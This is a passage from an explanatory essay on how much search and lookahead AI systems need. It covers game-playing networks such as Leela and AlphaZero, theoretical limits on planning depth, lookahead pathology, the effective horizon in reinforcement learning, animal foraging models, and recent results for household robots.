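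Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. The networks ranged in size from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved copies at different stages of training, then tested copies on the 9-by-9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. For each tenfold increase in training computation, a program could reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search.

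Suppose a program needs to examine 225 positions per move to reach a certain level. With ten times as much training it would need 15, and with a hundred times as much it would need only one, which amounts to playing straight from the network. In general, the search needed is proportional to

**(training computation)^(−1.18)**

until it reaches one position. Replacing a search of 64 positions, the size Jones used in training, takes about 35 times as much training.

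The result surprised Jones, who had thought of computation during a game as much less demanding than computation during training and had not expected one to replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network across all the positions that might arise. However, training happens once and search happens at every move, so over enough games, extra training will save more computation than it uses.

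Jones's programs searched before every move of their training games, so the "training computation" that replaced search during play already included a great deal of search. The results therefore don't show how well a network would do if it had never learned from search. Nine-by-nine Hex is also small enough for the best programs to play perfectly. In chess or Go, a network might have weaknesses that take more computation to train away.

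### Does "no search" mean "no lookahead"?

A network that chooses a move in a single pass might rely entirely on patterns in the current position, or it might also work out future moves internally, as the Sokoban network described earlier does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for this internal lookahead in Leela's policy network.

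Their version of the network has 15 layers, and each layer keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for every square of the board. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not, because simple patterns are less likely to be enough to solve these. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network anticipates the checkmate, its activations for h4 should affect whether it moves the knight to g6.

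To test this, Jenner and colleagues used a technique called activation patching:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability it gave to the correct move.
2. They ran it again on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece removed. They chose alterations that changed the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network.
3. They copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell.

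The square where the player's next move would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. Among the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most influential in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 percent.

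They also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Its strength is one of about 1.5 million that the network has for each position. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less.

Finally, they trained a simple classifier to read the player's next move from the network's activations. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of classifier on a network with random settings. A classifier can pick up information that the network never uses, but this result and the two interventions together are strong evidence that the network represents future moves and relies on them.

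Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions that the network solves, so their results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. They also followed only one line of moves per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternative lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers several lines, although this depends heavily on the position.

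The gap between Leela's policy and the full program therefore measures what an external search adds to whatever lookahead the network already does.

### Winning moves that the network finds and then rejects

Internal lookahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the same Leela network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. They call these "forgotten puzzles". After filtering for difficult positions much as Jenner and colleagues had done, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

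The lookahead itself seems to work on the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them and again found that the network represented the future moves of the winning line, and that these representations affected the probability of the correct move. The final layers then shifted toward a safer move. In this filtered set, 87 percent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers adjusted the network's activations to weaken its bias toward safe moves, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

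The preference for safety is probably useful most of the time. If the calculation stops one layer early, the network plays at a rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the full network. The last layer therefore adds almost 600 points, even though it discards some winning moves.

These failures also help explain why even a small search is useful. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value function rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move its policy chose. Comparing the two ratings would have been enough to pick the winning move over the policy's move.

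### Does the network do almost all the work?

The essayist Gwern Branwen has disputed the claim that neural networks can't reproduce tree search without an exorbitant amount of computation. In Branwen's view, a policy network is already very strong without search, which mainly corrects an occasional blind spot by checking a few moves ahead. The benefit of additional search then falls off steeply. Citing Jones, Branwen expected that a larger network with ten to a thousand times more computation could match anything the smaller one does with search.

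A critic replied that AlphaGo Zero's network was not very strong without search and questioned whether Jones's results applied to the systems under discussion. The critic also cited experiments by Hamrick and colleagues in which MuZero played small-board Go without search.

The evidence supports Branwen's view that the networks are strong on their own. AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong as the program that beat the European champion, and the best searchless chess networks would beat most human players. The critic's description, "not very strong", is fair only in comparison with the full program. A developer who had to give up either the network or the search would do better to keep the network. Even the original AlphaGo's self-play network, which was much weaker than AlphaGo Zero's, usually beat Pachi, a program that searched without any comparable network.

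Search also corrects blind spots, as in the forgotten puzzles, but that leaves much of its benefit unexplained. One step of lookahead gives Leela 126 points, and the rest of the 400-simulation search adds another 440. If search mostly caught obvious oversights, the first step should account for far more of the total.

A program that scores 96 percent against its own network playing without search gains a great deal of strength from search. The claim that the network does "almost all the work" is therefore hard to defend. There is also no fixed way to divide the credit between the network and search, because each makes the other more effective.

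Branwen's prediction about larger networks is harder to judge. At Jones's exchange rate between training and search, replacing Leela's 400 simulations would take about 160 times as much training, which is within Branwen's range. AlphaGo Zero is a harder case for the prediction. At its training speed, it could run about 20,000 simulations in the five seconds allowed for each tournament move, or perhaps half that with its larger final network. Replacing those would take roughly 2,500 to 4,500 times as much training. Both estimates apply a rate from a small Hex board to much more complex games, so they show only that the prediction is not absurd.

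In chess, the prediction has not yet come true on the scale that Ruoss and colleagues set up. The strongest Chessformer player without a search tree is rated 2466, even though it looks one step ahead. Leela reached 2858 in 2024 with an older network and 400 simulations, and would be expected to score about 90 percent against that Chessformer player.

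## When does looking further ahead help?

Most of what Leela gains from search comes from looking more than one step ahead. If its value function were perfect, one step would be enough, because Leela could compare the true values of the positions that follow each legal move and pick the best one. As in noughts and crosses, the depth a player needs depends partly on how well it judges positions.

The true value has to reflect how soon a reward arrives. Otherwise a player in a winning position may never finish the game, a weakness that Ruoss and colleagues had to correct in their chess network. A common remedy is a **discount factor**, a number g between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If g is 0.9, a win three steps away is worth 0.73 and a win five steps away is worth 0.59, so a player who looks only one step ahead will still choose the quicker win.

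### How search makes up for a poor value function

Real value functions contain errors, and discounting makes it possible to calculate how much a search can reduce their effect. Suppose an agent has a perfect model and a value function that is never wrong by more than e. Before each move, it searches h steps ahead, adds up the rewards along each path, and uses the value function to estimate the value of the state where the path ends.

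1. The rewards along the path are exact, so the only error comes from the value function at the end. That error is at most e, and h steps of discounting shrink it to g^h × e.
2. The agent's rating of each possible first move is therefore wrong by at most g^h × e. In the worst case, it rates the best move too low by that amount and another move too high by the same amount. It can then choose a move that is worse than the best by up to 2 × g^h × e.
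3. The agent searches again before every later move and could lose the same amount each time. Losses further in the future count for less, so the total is at most the loss on one move multiplied by 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − g).

The agent's total loss, compared with perfect play, is therefore at most

**2 × g^h × e / (1 − g)**

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on learning to control simulated bodies, includes the one-step version of this result. With a perfect value function, e is zero, so the loss is zero even when h is 1.

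Suppose g is 0.9, e is 0.1, and the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so its total reward is worth at most 10.

| Steps searched | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.24 |

A better value function could achieve the same thing. An agent that looked only one step ahead would match the 20-step figure if its value function were about seven times as accurate, with a largest error of 0.0135 instead of 0.1.

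Searching deeper reduces the largest possible loss by less when the distant future matters more. With g at 0.9, going from 1 step to 20 lowers that loss by 86 percent. With g at 0.99, the same extra search lowers it by only 17 percent, because discounting over 20 steps shrinks the value function's error just slightly. AlphaGo's training target was the undiscounted result of the game, so g is 1 and the formula gives no limit on the loss. In such games, deeper search has to help in other ways, such as by reaching the end of the game or positions that are easier to judge.

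The formula also describes only the worst case. An agent's actual loss may be far below the limit, and it can rise with deeper search even while the limit falls.

### When the model is wrong

AlphaGo's model is the rules of Go, which give the exact result of every move. If a model instead predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and one wrong prediction makes all later ones wrong, a five-step prediction has a 77 percent chance of being right and a 20-step prediction has a 36 percent chance. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) adds model errors to a bound similar to the one above. In its formula, the error for a reward t steps ahead is t times the model's single-step error, because any of the earlier predictions could be wrong.

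A shorter planning horizon can then produce better behaviour, even if the agent has unlimited time to compute. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains this as a form of overfitting, which means mistaking accidents of a small sample for real patterns. The paper separates the discount factor that defines success from the one the agent plans with. Lowering the planning discount factor makes the agent care less about distant rewards, which has the effect of shortening its horizon. By a common rule of thumb, a discount factor of g gives a horizon of 1 / (1 − g) steps, which is 100 steps for 0.99 and two for 0.5.

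If the planning discount factor is zero, the agent takes the largest immediate reward. Its predictions about what happens next can't affect its choice, so errors in them do no harm. As the discount factor rises, the choice depends more on those predictions, and the data can lead the agent to a wider range of policies. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 policies that assign one action to each state. For known rewards, Jiang and colleagues prove that the number that could look optimal starts at one and grows to at least 256. With more policies to choose from, the agent can more easily find one that looks excellent only because of gaps in the data.

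They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size. The agent estimated its model from 5 to 50 short runs of ten random actions each, planned perfectly within that model, and then applied the plan to the true problem, which had a discount factor of 0.99. On average, the best discount for planning was between 0.4 and 0.65, which gives a horizon of about two or three steps, compared with 100 for the true problem. The best discount rose with more data. No single horizon was best for every amount of data, but the researchers came close to the best result each time by testing different horizons on held-out data.

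Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with an accurate model and a limited search budget. They ran Monte Carlo tree search on RockSample, a benchmark in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks, with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs per decision. At every budget, the rover earned the most reward with an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased with the budget. A few thousand runs can represent the next few steps fairly well, but they cover only a tiny and possibly misleading sample of what could happen much later.

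### Games in which deeper search makes worse choices

Looking further ahead can lead to worse decisions, even when the player knows the rules perfectly and searches every sequence of moves to the chosen depth. Nau (1980) proved this in *Pathology on Game Trees* for an infinite class of artificial game trees. As the search got deeper, the available moves became more likely to all receive the same rating, so the player more often had to choose at random.

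In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) then found the same effect in a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards one half, then the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If that square holds a one, the player who moved last wins. A sensible way to evaluate a board is to count the ones.

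Nau calculated how often a player would choose correctly when one half was a forced win and the other a forced loss. Fifteen moves from the end, the results were:

| Moves searched | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% |
| 5 | 56.3% |
| 10 | 53.8% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 14 | 100% |

A player who searched 13 moves ahead did barely better than chance, while one who searched 14 could identify the winner with certainty. Counting ones becomes more reliable as the game goes on, and three moves from the end it picks the right half 95 percent of the time. Players who searched deeper therefore used better evaluations but still made worse choices.

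The trouble seems to be that the squares in Pearl's game are independent of each other, so a strong position is no more likely than a weak one to lead to other strong positions. In chess, by contrast, a player who is a rook ahead will usually still be ahead after a few reasonable moves. Nau built a version of Pearl's game in which strong positions do tend to lead to other strong positions, by making each square depend on the sequence of cuts that led to it. In that version, with 14 moves left, a one-move search chose correctly 88 percent of the time and a ten-move search 97 percent.

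Chess programs have gained a great deal from deeper search, but it can sometimes do harm in real games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found such cases in two chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. The problem also occurs in tasks without an opponent, such as the puzzle and, according to *Thinking Too Much*, finding routes across a map.

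Monte Carlo tree search can also suffer from lookahead pathology, in which more search leads to worse decisions. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) generated artificial games in which they could set each position's critical rate, the share of alternatives to a winning move that would give the opponent the win. At a critical rate of 1, where every alternative loses, the program made worse decisions as its search grew, whatever the other settings. The effect almost disappeared at a rate of 0.5.

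Averaging is part of the cause. Far enough down the tree, a good move and a bad move lead to nearly the same mix of won and lost positions, so their averages become hard to tell apart. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested the standard version of the method, which has no policy network. AlphaGo's policy network probably reduces the problem by concentrating the search on a few strong moves.

They also used Stockfish to estimate critical rates in chess, and the rate was above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled. Yet Leela gains hundreds of rating points from search, so a game can be unforgiving without behaving like their artificial ones. The results show that deeper search isn't always better, but they don't show that it often hurts strong game programs.

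### How far ahead does an agent have to look while learning?

Many successful learning programs have no model of their environment to search. They try actions, mostly at random at first, and repeat what works. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked why this works in some environments and fails in others. They explain the difference with the effective horizon, which measures how much lookahead an environment would require if the agent could judge the future only by acting at random.

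They define it with a simple procedure. At each step, the agent tries every sequence of k actions, follows each sequence with random moves until the episode ends, and repeats this m times. It averages the scores for each sequence and takes the first action of the best one. If there are A actions to choose from, this means A^k × m trial runs per step. The **effective horizon** is the smallest value of

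**k + log_A(m)**

over all choices of k, where m is the smallest number of repeats that gives the procedure at least an even chance of finding the best policy. The logarithm converts repeats into an equivalent number of steps of search.

Suppose there are four actions. If looking one step ahead requires 256 repeats, the sum is 1 + 4 = 5, because 256 is 4⁴. If looking two steps ahead requires 16 repeats, or 4², the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. If looking three steps ahead also requires 16 repeats, the sum is 3 + 2 = 5. The effective horizon would then be 4, the smallest sum, even if the task takes hundreds of steps.

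Laidlaw and colleagues calculated this for 155 environments in which the same action always has the same result: shortened versions of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of generated video games, and 33 small grid worlds. The episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. For each environment, they used a computer to list every reachable state, so they could work out the best policy exactly.

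In 104 of the 155 environments, about two thirds, the agent could play perfectly by looking one step ahead and assuming it would act at random from then on. In those environments, the action with the best average score under random play was also the best action for an expert, even if random play itself scored poorly. The researchers compared this with the success of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that builds no search tree.

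| | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Best action under random play is always optimal | 80 | 24 |
| It is not always optimal | 15 | 36 |

A task's effective horizon can be much shorter than its length, as in the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway. With three actions to choose from at each step, the worst possible 50-step task would take about 10²⁵ steps of experience to solve. The Freeway task has an effective horizon of at most 10.2, and PPO solved it in under 1.5 million steps.

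These results support the view that many long tasks need little lookahead, but none of the environments contains an opponent that learns or plans. Researchers also tend to adopt benchmarks on which existing algorithms make some progress, which may favour environments with short effective horizons. The measure also does not account for an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states.

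A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), added randomness to the same 155 environments by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. The one-step rule still came close to the best result in more than half of them. Many of the others needed two to five steps.

### An animal that sees three steps ahead

The economist Herbert Simon used a simpler model in 1956 to ask how much foresight an animal needs to survive. Franks, in *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies*, describes it in detail. The animal lives on a network of paths, with food at a few randomly scattered junctions. It wanders at random until it sees food, walks to it and eats. Its chance of finding the next meal before it starves is

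**1 − (1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v)**

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the proportion of junctions that have food.
- d is the number of paths leading on from each junction.
- v is the number of moves ahead that the animal can see.
- H is the number of moves it can make between meals without starving.

Each move brings d^v new junctions into view. The animal needs its last v moves to reach food at the edge of its vision, which leaves H − v moves for exploring. The formula raises 1 − p, the chance that a single junction is empty, to the total number of junctions the animal would see.

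In Simon's example, one junction in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each, the animal sees three moves ahead, and it has 100 moves for exploring. Every move reveals 1,000 new junctions, so there is a 9.5 percent chance of spotting food each time. Over 100 moves the animal would see 100,000 junctions, and its chance of survival is about 99.995 percent. Other ranges of vision, with the same 100 moves for exploring, give these results:

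| Moves ahead the animal can see | Chance of reaching the next meal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 63.2% |
| 3 | 99.995% |
| 4 | over 99.999% |

Seeing three moves ahead gives the animal almost all the benefit of looking ahead. Seeing a fourth would help if food became scarcer. If only one junction in a million had food, the animal would need to see five moves ahead to be as safe as before.

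More branching means a Go search needs more computation, but it helps Simon's animal by putting more food within its sight. Simon assumed that the animal sees all these junctions without effort and needs only a satisfactory route, not the best one. In his model, the animal has no competitors, and a wrong turn only uses up a move. Franks notes that biologists have criticised this approach, arguing that competition would favour efficient animals over those that merely get by.

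### When does planning help an animal escape?

Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated an animal crossing a grid to reach safety while a predator chased it. The predator pursued aggressively, with some randomness. The researchers varied how far the prey could see and how many obstacles were on the grid.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing moves. The planning prey used Monte Carlo tree search with accurate models of the terrain and the predator's behavior. The habit-based prey picked a complete route from a collection of the planner's successful escapes and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did. Both animals therefore began with good knowledge of the terrain.

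In open surroundings, which represented open water, the prey survived more often when it could see further, and seeing further also made extra planning more useful. But the successful routes were simple and similar, mostly keeping close to the edge. A prey that repeated them from habit survived about as often as the best planner.

On simulated land, the benefit of planning depended on how cluttered the ground was, which Mugan and MacIver measured on a scale from 0 (empty) to 0.9. Planning helped most between 0.4 and 0.6, where open patches alternated with clusters of obstacles, roughly as in a savanna. There, prey that planned could slip out of sight or lure the predator the wrong way, and they survived clearly more often than prey that followed habits. There was no clear difference at lower levels of clutter, where prey had few places to hide, or at higher levels, where they had few routes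 to choose from.

The experiment is weaker evidence about planning in general, because the habit-based prey could not react to the predator. A well-trained policy that used the predator's position might have done much better without searching. The simulations therefore show where a fixed routine fails, but only suggest where an agent needs to plan as it acts.

Looking further ahead helps only as far as an agent has information to plan with. *A short natural history of mental time travels* relates this to evolution. Underwater, most of what a fish can see is already within striking distance, so reacting quickly helps more than choosing carefully. Animals can see at least a hundred times further in air, which gives them time to compare their options.

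### What makes a task need more lookahead?

Planning too shallowly hurts performance more in some tasks than in others, even with an accurate model. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies several properties of the rewards and of how one state leads to the next that limit this loss. Four features of a task are particularly useful for judging how far ahead an agent has to look.

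**Opponents** make rare dangers important. Suppose a plan works against nine of ten possible responses. It succeeds 90 percent of the time if the response is picked at random with equal odds, but always fails against an opponent who notices the tenth and chooses it. The agent therefore has to look for the one reply that ruins the plan, and then for an answer to it. In Simon's world, nothing searches for weaknesses in the animal, so the animal can ignore unlikely misfortunes.

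An agent has to catch **irreversible mistakes** before making them. In Sokoban, for example, the player has to check where a box will end up before pushing it. Suppose an agent chooses wrongly 5 percent of the time in a task of 50 steps. If it can undo each mistake with two extra steps, the mistakes add about five steps in total. If any mistake ends the task, the agent completes it only 8 percent of the time. Lookahead helps only if it reaches far enough to reveal the mistake. In the least forgiving games that Nguyen and Ramanujan built, extra search made the choices worse.

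**Delayed feedback** adds little need for lookahead if the final score still reflects partial success. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the effective horizon was equally short whether tasks gave a point for each right action or gave the same points only at the end. A student who sees only the total mark for a test can still learn which answers were right by changing one at a time. A combination lock, however, gives no sign of progress until every digit is correct. In a task like that, where only one sequence of actions earns any reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the task. Developers can shorten it by adding rewards for intermediate progress. When Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 such changes to their grid worlds, the effective horizon predicted much of the effect on learning speed.

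An agent that can **correct course** can manage with a plan that covers only part of the task. The planning prey could search about six moves ahead, although safety was at least 14 moves away. It made a new plan after every move, so each plan only had to guide one move well. Many household tasks seem to allow the same approach, as long as the person or robot notices errors in time to fix them.

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant knows roughly where its nest is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. The complexity of its winding path comes from the beach. The ant usually gets home this way with almost no planning, but it can easily get caught in a long detour that it would have avoided if it had seen the obstacle from further away.

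## Do everyday physical tasks need little planning?

Several AI researchers of the 1980s and early 1990s thought that people get through most of the day by dealing with things as they come up, much as Simon's ant gets home. Their work is still the best argument that everyday physical tasks need little lookahead. Robots can now attempt long household chores, so we can also test this claim against evidence.

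### The case for improvisation

When Agre and Chapman published *Pengi* (1987), AI researchers generally assumed that organised behaviour comes from making a plan and following it. Agre and Chapman agreed that people often do this, but argued that the world is too complex and uncertain, and people have to act too quickly, for plans to explain most of what they do. Even with a plan, a person constantly has to decide what to do now. Agre (1988) called improvisation the main way people get along in the world.

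Agre and Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*). Pengi had no explicit model of the game to simulate the bees' next moves with, yet its play looked planned.

Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* went further, saying that activity doesn't require plans and that plans are not necessarily useful. The paper was a reply to Matthew Ginsberg, who had criticised "universal plans" and extended the criticism to Pengi. A universal plan fixes a response to every possible situation in advance. Its size is an obvious problem, since describing situations with just 40 yes-or-no facts gives about a trillion to cover. A neural network doesn't have to store a trillion answers, because it can respond sensibly to situations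 that resemble its training data, but it still needs good examples to learn from.

Rodney Brooks applied similar ideas to robots. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked without supervision in ordinary offices and had no central system for making decisions. Brooks rejected explicit goals and the detailed, objective models that AI researchers usually built. Critics took him to be rejecting all internal models, but a later review with almost the same title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that a robot may have partial models of the world.

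People also arrange their surroundings so that they need less foresight. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill treat the conventions an agent maintains as part of its environment, and study how those conventions reduce the computation a task takes. A cook who always puts the knife back in the same place doesn't have to plan a search for it, but a robot in a stranger's kitchen has no such habits to rely on.

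### Little lookahead does not mean easy

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a different point, which people often confuse with this one. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, he estimated that average computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal to them at chess, and a million times less capable at perception and controlling movement.

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec argues that people do arithmetic with a brain poorly suited to it. Tens of billions of neurons in the visual and motor systems process only about one digit a second. The same brain, rewired into 10 billion simple arithmetic circuits, would easily outperform an early computer. Seeing and walking feel effortless only because people are so good at them.

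How much computation a skill takes is separate from how many future steps an agent has to consider. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With ten discs, the shortest solution is 1,023 moves long, but a program of a few lines can list them all. Pushing a plug into a socket takes hardly any lookahead but is still very difficult for a robot.

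*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports trials in which researchers connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, to eight real robots without training it for any of them. The model succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up a rigid object and put it somewhere else. It failed in all 11 attempts to insert a plug, which were spread across three robots.

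Everyday tasks could therefore need little lookahead and still require a great deal of intelligence, as long as that intelligence is not mainly the ability to search through possible futures.

### From camera images to a burst of movement

Many current robots run on a **vision-language-action model**, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Developers start with a network that already relates images to text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is one of the most widely used of these models, and the company has since published a successor, *π0.7* (2026).

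Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, adapted π0.5 to a simulated robot with wheels and two arms. Their program repeats this cycle:

1. It takes one picture from the robot's head and one from each wrist, and converts each picture into 256 lists of numbers.
2. The main network combines these with the positions of the robot's joints and a code for the task. The original π0.5 reads a written instruction, but Larchenko and colleagues used a learned code because the list of tasks was fixed.
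3. A smaller network, the action expert, produces 30 successive commands for the base, torso, arms and grippers, equal to about one second of movement.
4. The robot carries out the first part of this burst, and the program takes new pictures.

The action expert starts from random numbers and turns them into commands over 20 rounds. In training, the program mixes each correct command with random noise:

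**mixture = t × noise + (1 − t) × command**

Here t is 1 for pure noise and 0 for the correct command. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the command. The simplest procedure for generating a movement starts with noise and subtracts a twentieth of the predicted difference in each round.

If the right command for one joint is 0.4 and the random starting value is 1.2, the network removes the difference of 0.8 over 20 rounds, lowering the value by 0.04 each time. A full burst has 630 such numbers (30 commands with 21 parts each), and the network adjusts them all together.

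These rounds refine a single burst. The program doesn't choose among several bursts by predicting what each would lead to, as AlphaGo does with moves. The network might still look ahead internally, as Leela's policy network does in chess.

The training data also contains planning. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), the competition for which Larchenko and colleagues built their system, provides 20,000 demonstrations, totalling 1,950 hours, in which people steer the simulated robot through whole chores. The operators knew the goal and could choose a sensible order for the steps. A network that imitates them can reproduce that order without working it out, so its success doesn't show that the task needs no planning.

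### How well do robots do household chores?

The BEHAVIOR competition covers 100 chores in simulated houses, including putting away groceries, chopping an onion and making pizza. A human operator takes 352 seconds per chore on average, which amounts to more than 10,000 commands at 30 per second. A robot fully succeeds only if it meets every condition of the goal. It also receives a Q-score, which the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) defines as the share of sub-goals that the robot completes.

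He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, whose team came second in 2026, give the official results:

| Entry | Chores | Time limit, compared with human operators | Full successes | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 2 times | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| 2026 winner | 100 | 1.5 times | 48.2% | 0.683 |
| 2026 second place | 100 | 1.5 times | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| 2026 third place | 100 | 1.5 times | 39.6% | 0.596 |

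The best entry's success rate nearly quadrupled in a year, although the robots had less time and twice as many chores. The team that won in 2026 had managed 7.6 percent the year before. This supports the premise that everyday physical tasks need little planning, because robots that choose about a second or two of movement at a time can complete many chores that last several minutes. But the robots still failed more than half the time, and they had 200 demonstrations of every chore.

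Results elsewhere vary widely. On *PAIR* (2026), a test built from requests people said they would make of a robot in a smart home, six versions of vision-language-action models completed none of 120 episodes. The average request involved 9.9 subtasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports trials of 12 tabletop tasks on real robots, with 20 attempts at each. π0.5 succeeded in 27 percent of attempts, and the researchers' own model succeeded in 58 percent.

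Long chores can go wrong even if they require no foresight. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes a model that succeeded 78 percent of the time on single skills, such as opening a drawer, in a simulated kitchen. If a chore needs ten such skills, and each must work the first time, the chance of finishing is 0.78¹⁰, or about 8 percent. To finish half the time, the model would need to succeed at each skill about 93 percent of the time.

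The same model's results on longer tasks suggest that the difficulty of individual movements matters more than the number of steps. It succeeded in 90 percent of attempts at scrubbing a cutting board but in 22 percent of attempts at preparing coffee. It failed more than half the time even at positioning a mug for coffee, which counts as a single skill.

### Do the robots fail because they can't plan?

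On *PAIR*, models given correct plans still failed, which suggests that a lack of planning was not the main problem. The robots had to place an object somewhere in 117 of the 120 episodes, and the models managed this step 1.2 percent of the time. They usually failed earlier, when picking up the object or opening a door.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a more detailed comparison on RoboDojo, a set of manipulation tests. The researchers combined π0.5, which reacts quickly, with GPT-6 Astra, which is slow but can reason about the task:

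| Who controls the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% |
| π0.5 proposes movements and GPT-6 Astra reviews each one | 23.6% |
| The same, with four movements per review | 25.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra also studies demonstrations first, and reviews two movements at a time | 54.2% |

Dividing the task into subgoals did not help, but most RoboDojo tasks are short, with standard time limits that allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, so they leave little to plan at a high level. Checking and correcting the proposed movements raised the success rate to more than three times that of π0.5 alone, and studying demonstrations then roughly doubled it.

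Larchenko and colleagues reviewed how their winning 2025 system and its 2026 successor failed on ten longer chores from BEHAVIOR. Imprecise handling of objects accounted for about 30 failures in each year. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell from 13 to about 7. In some of these, the robot arrived at a closed fridge with an object in each hand and got stuck. A person could avoid this by opening the fridge first, which takes a little foresight.

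Better training data probably explains more of the decline in order failures than better planning does. In 2025, many demonstrations continued after the chore was complete, and the robot learned to stop too early. In 2026, Larchenko and colleagues removed these endings and redefined the stages of each task to match what the operators were doing.

Some failures that look like bad planning are failures of memory. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, give the example of a robot that picks up a radio, turns it on and puts it back. The robot sees nearly the same picture before and after pressing the button, so to choose correctly it needs to know what it has already done. It can't learn that by predicting the future, so their system tracks which stage of the task it has reached.

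A supervising program can also help a robot recover from mistakes. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* adds a reasoning model that monitors the robot, diagnoses what went wrong and suggests a correction. On the public BEHAVIOR tasks, this raised full successes from 40.6 to 45.4 percent. In the official results, entries based on the same two designs scored 30.9 percent without the supervisor and 32.0 percent with it, though they may have differed from the versions in the paper.

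Larchenko and colleagues found a much larger difference when they let GPT-6 Astra control the whole chore. On 14 tasks, its average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their learned policy. GPT-6 Astra had first practised on training versions of each task, where it saved the simulation before a difficult part, tried that part repeatedly and wrote a procedure for later use. The result is weaker evidence for planning than it looks, because the researchers chose these tasks mainly because their policy was weak there. GPT-6 Astra also had practice, precise distance measurements and as much time as it needed, since the simulation stopped while it reasoned. Its remaining failures were mostly in precise control.

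On balance, these experiments suggest that poor dexterity and reliability limit today's robots more than shallow planning does. Results from He and colleagues also support this. When they took the best result for each starting situation from all their past evaluations, the success rate rose from about 41 to 79.5 percent. The higher figure exaggerates what a single system could do, because it selects lucky attempts. Still, some version of their system had completed most of the chores at least once, so few of the chores were beyond its ability to look ahead.

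### Where robots still look ahead

Lookahead remains in several parts of these systems, but over very different distances.
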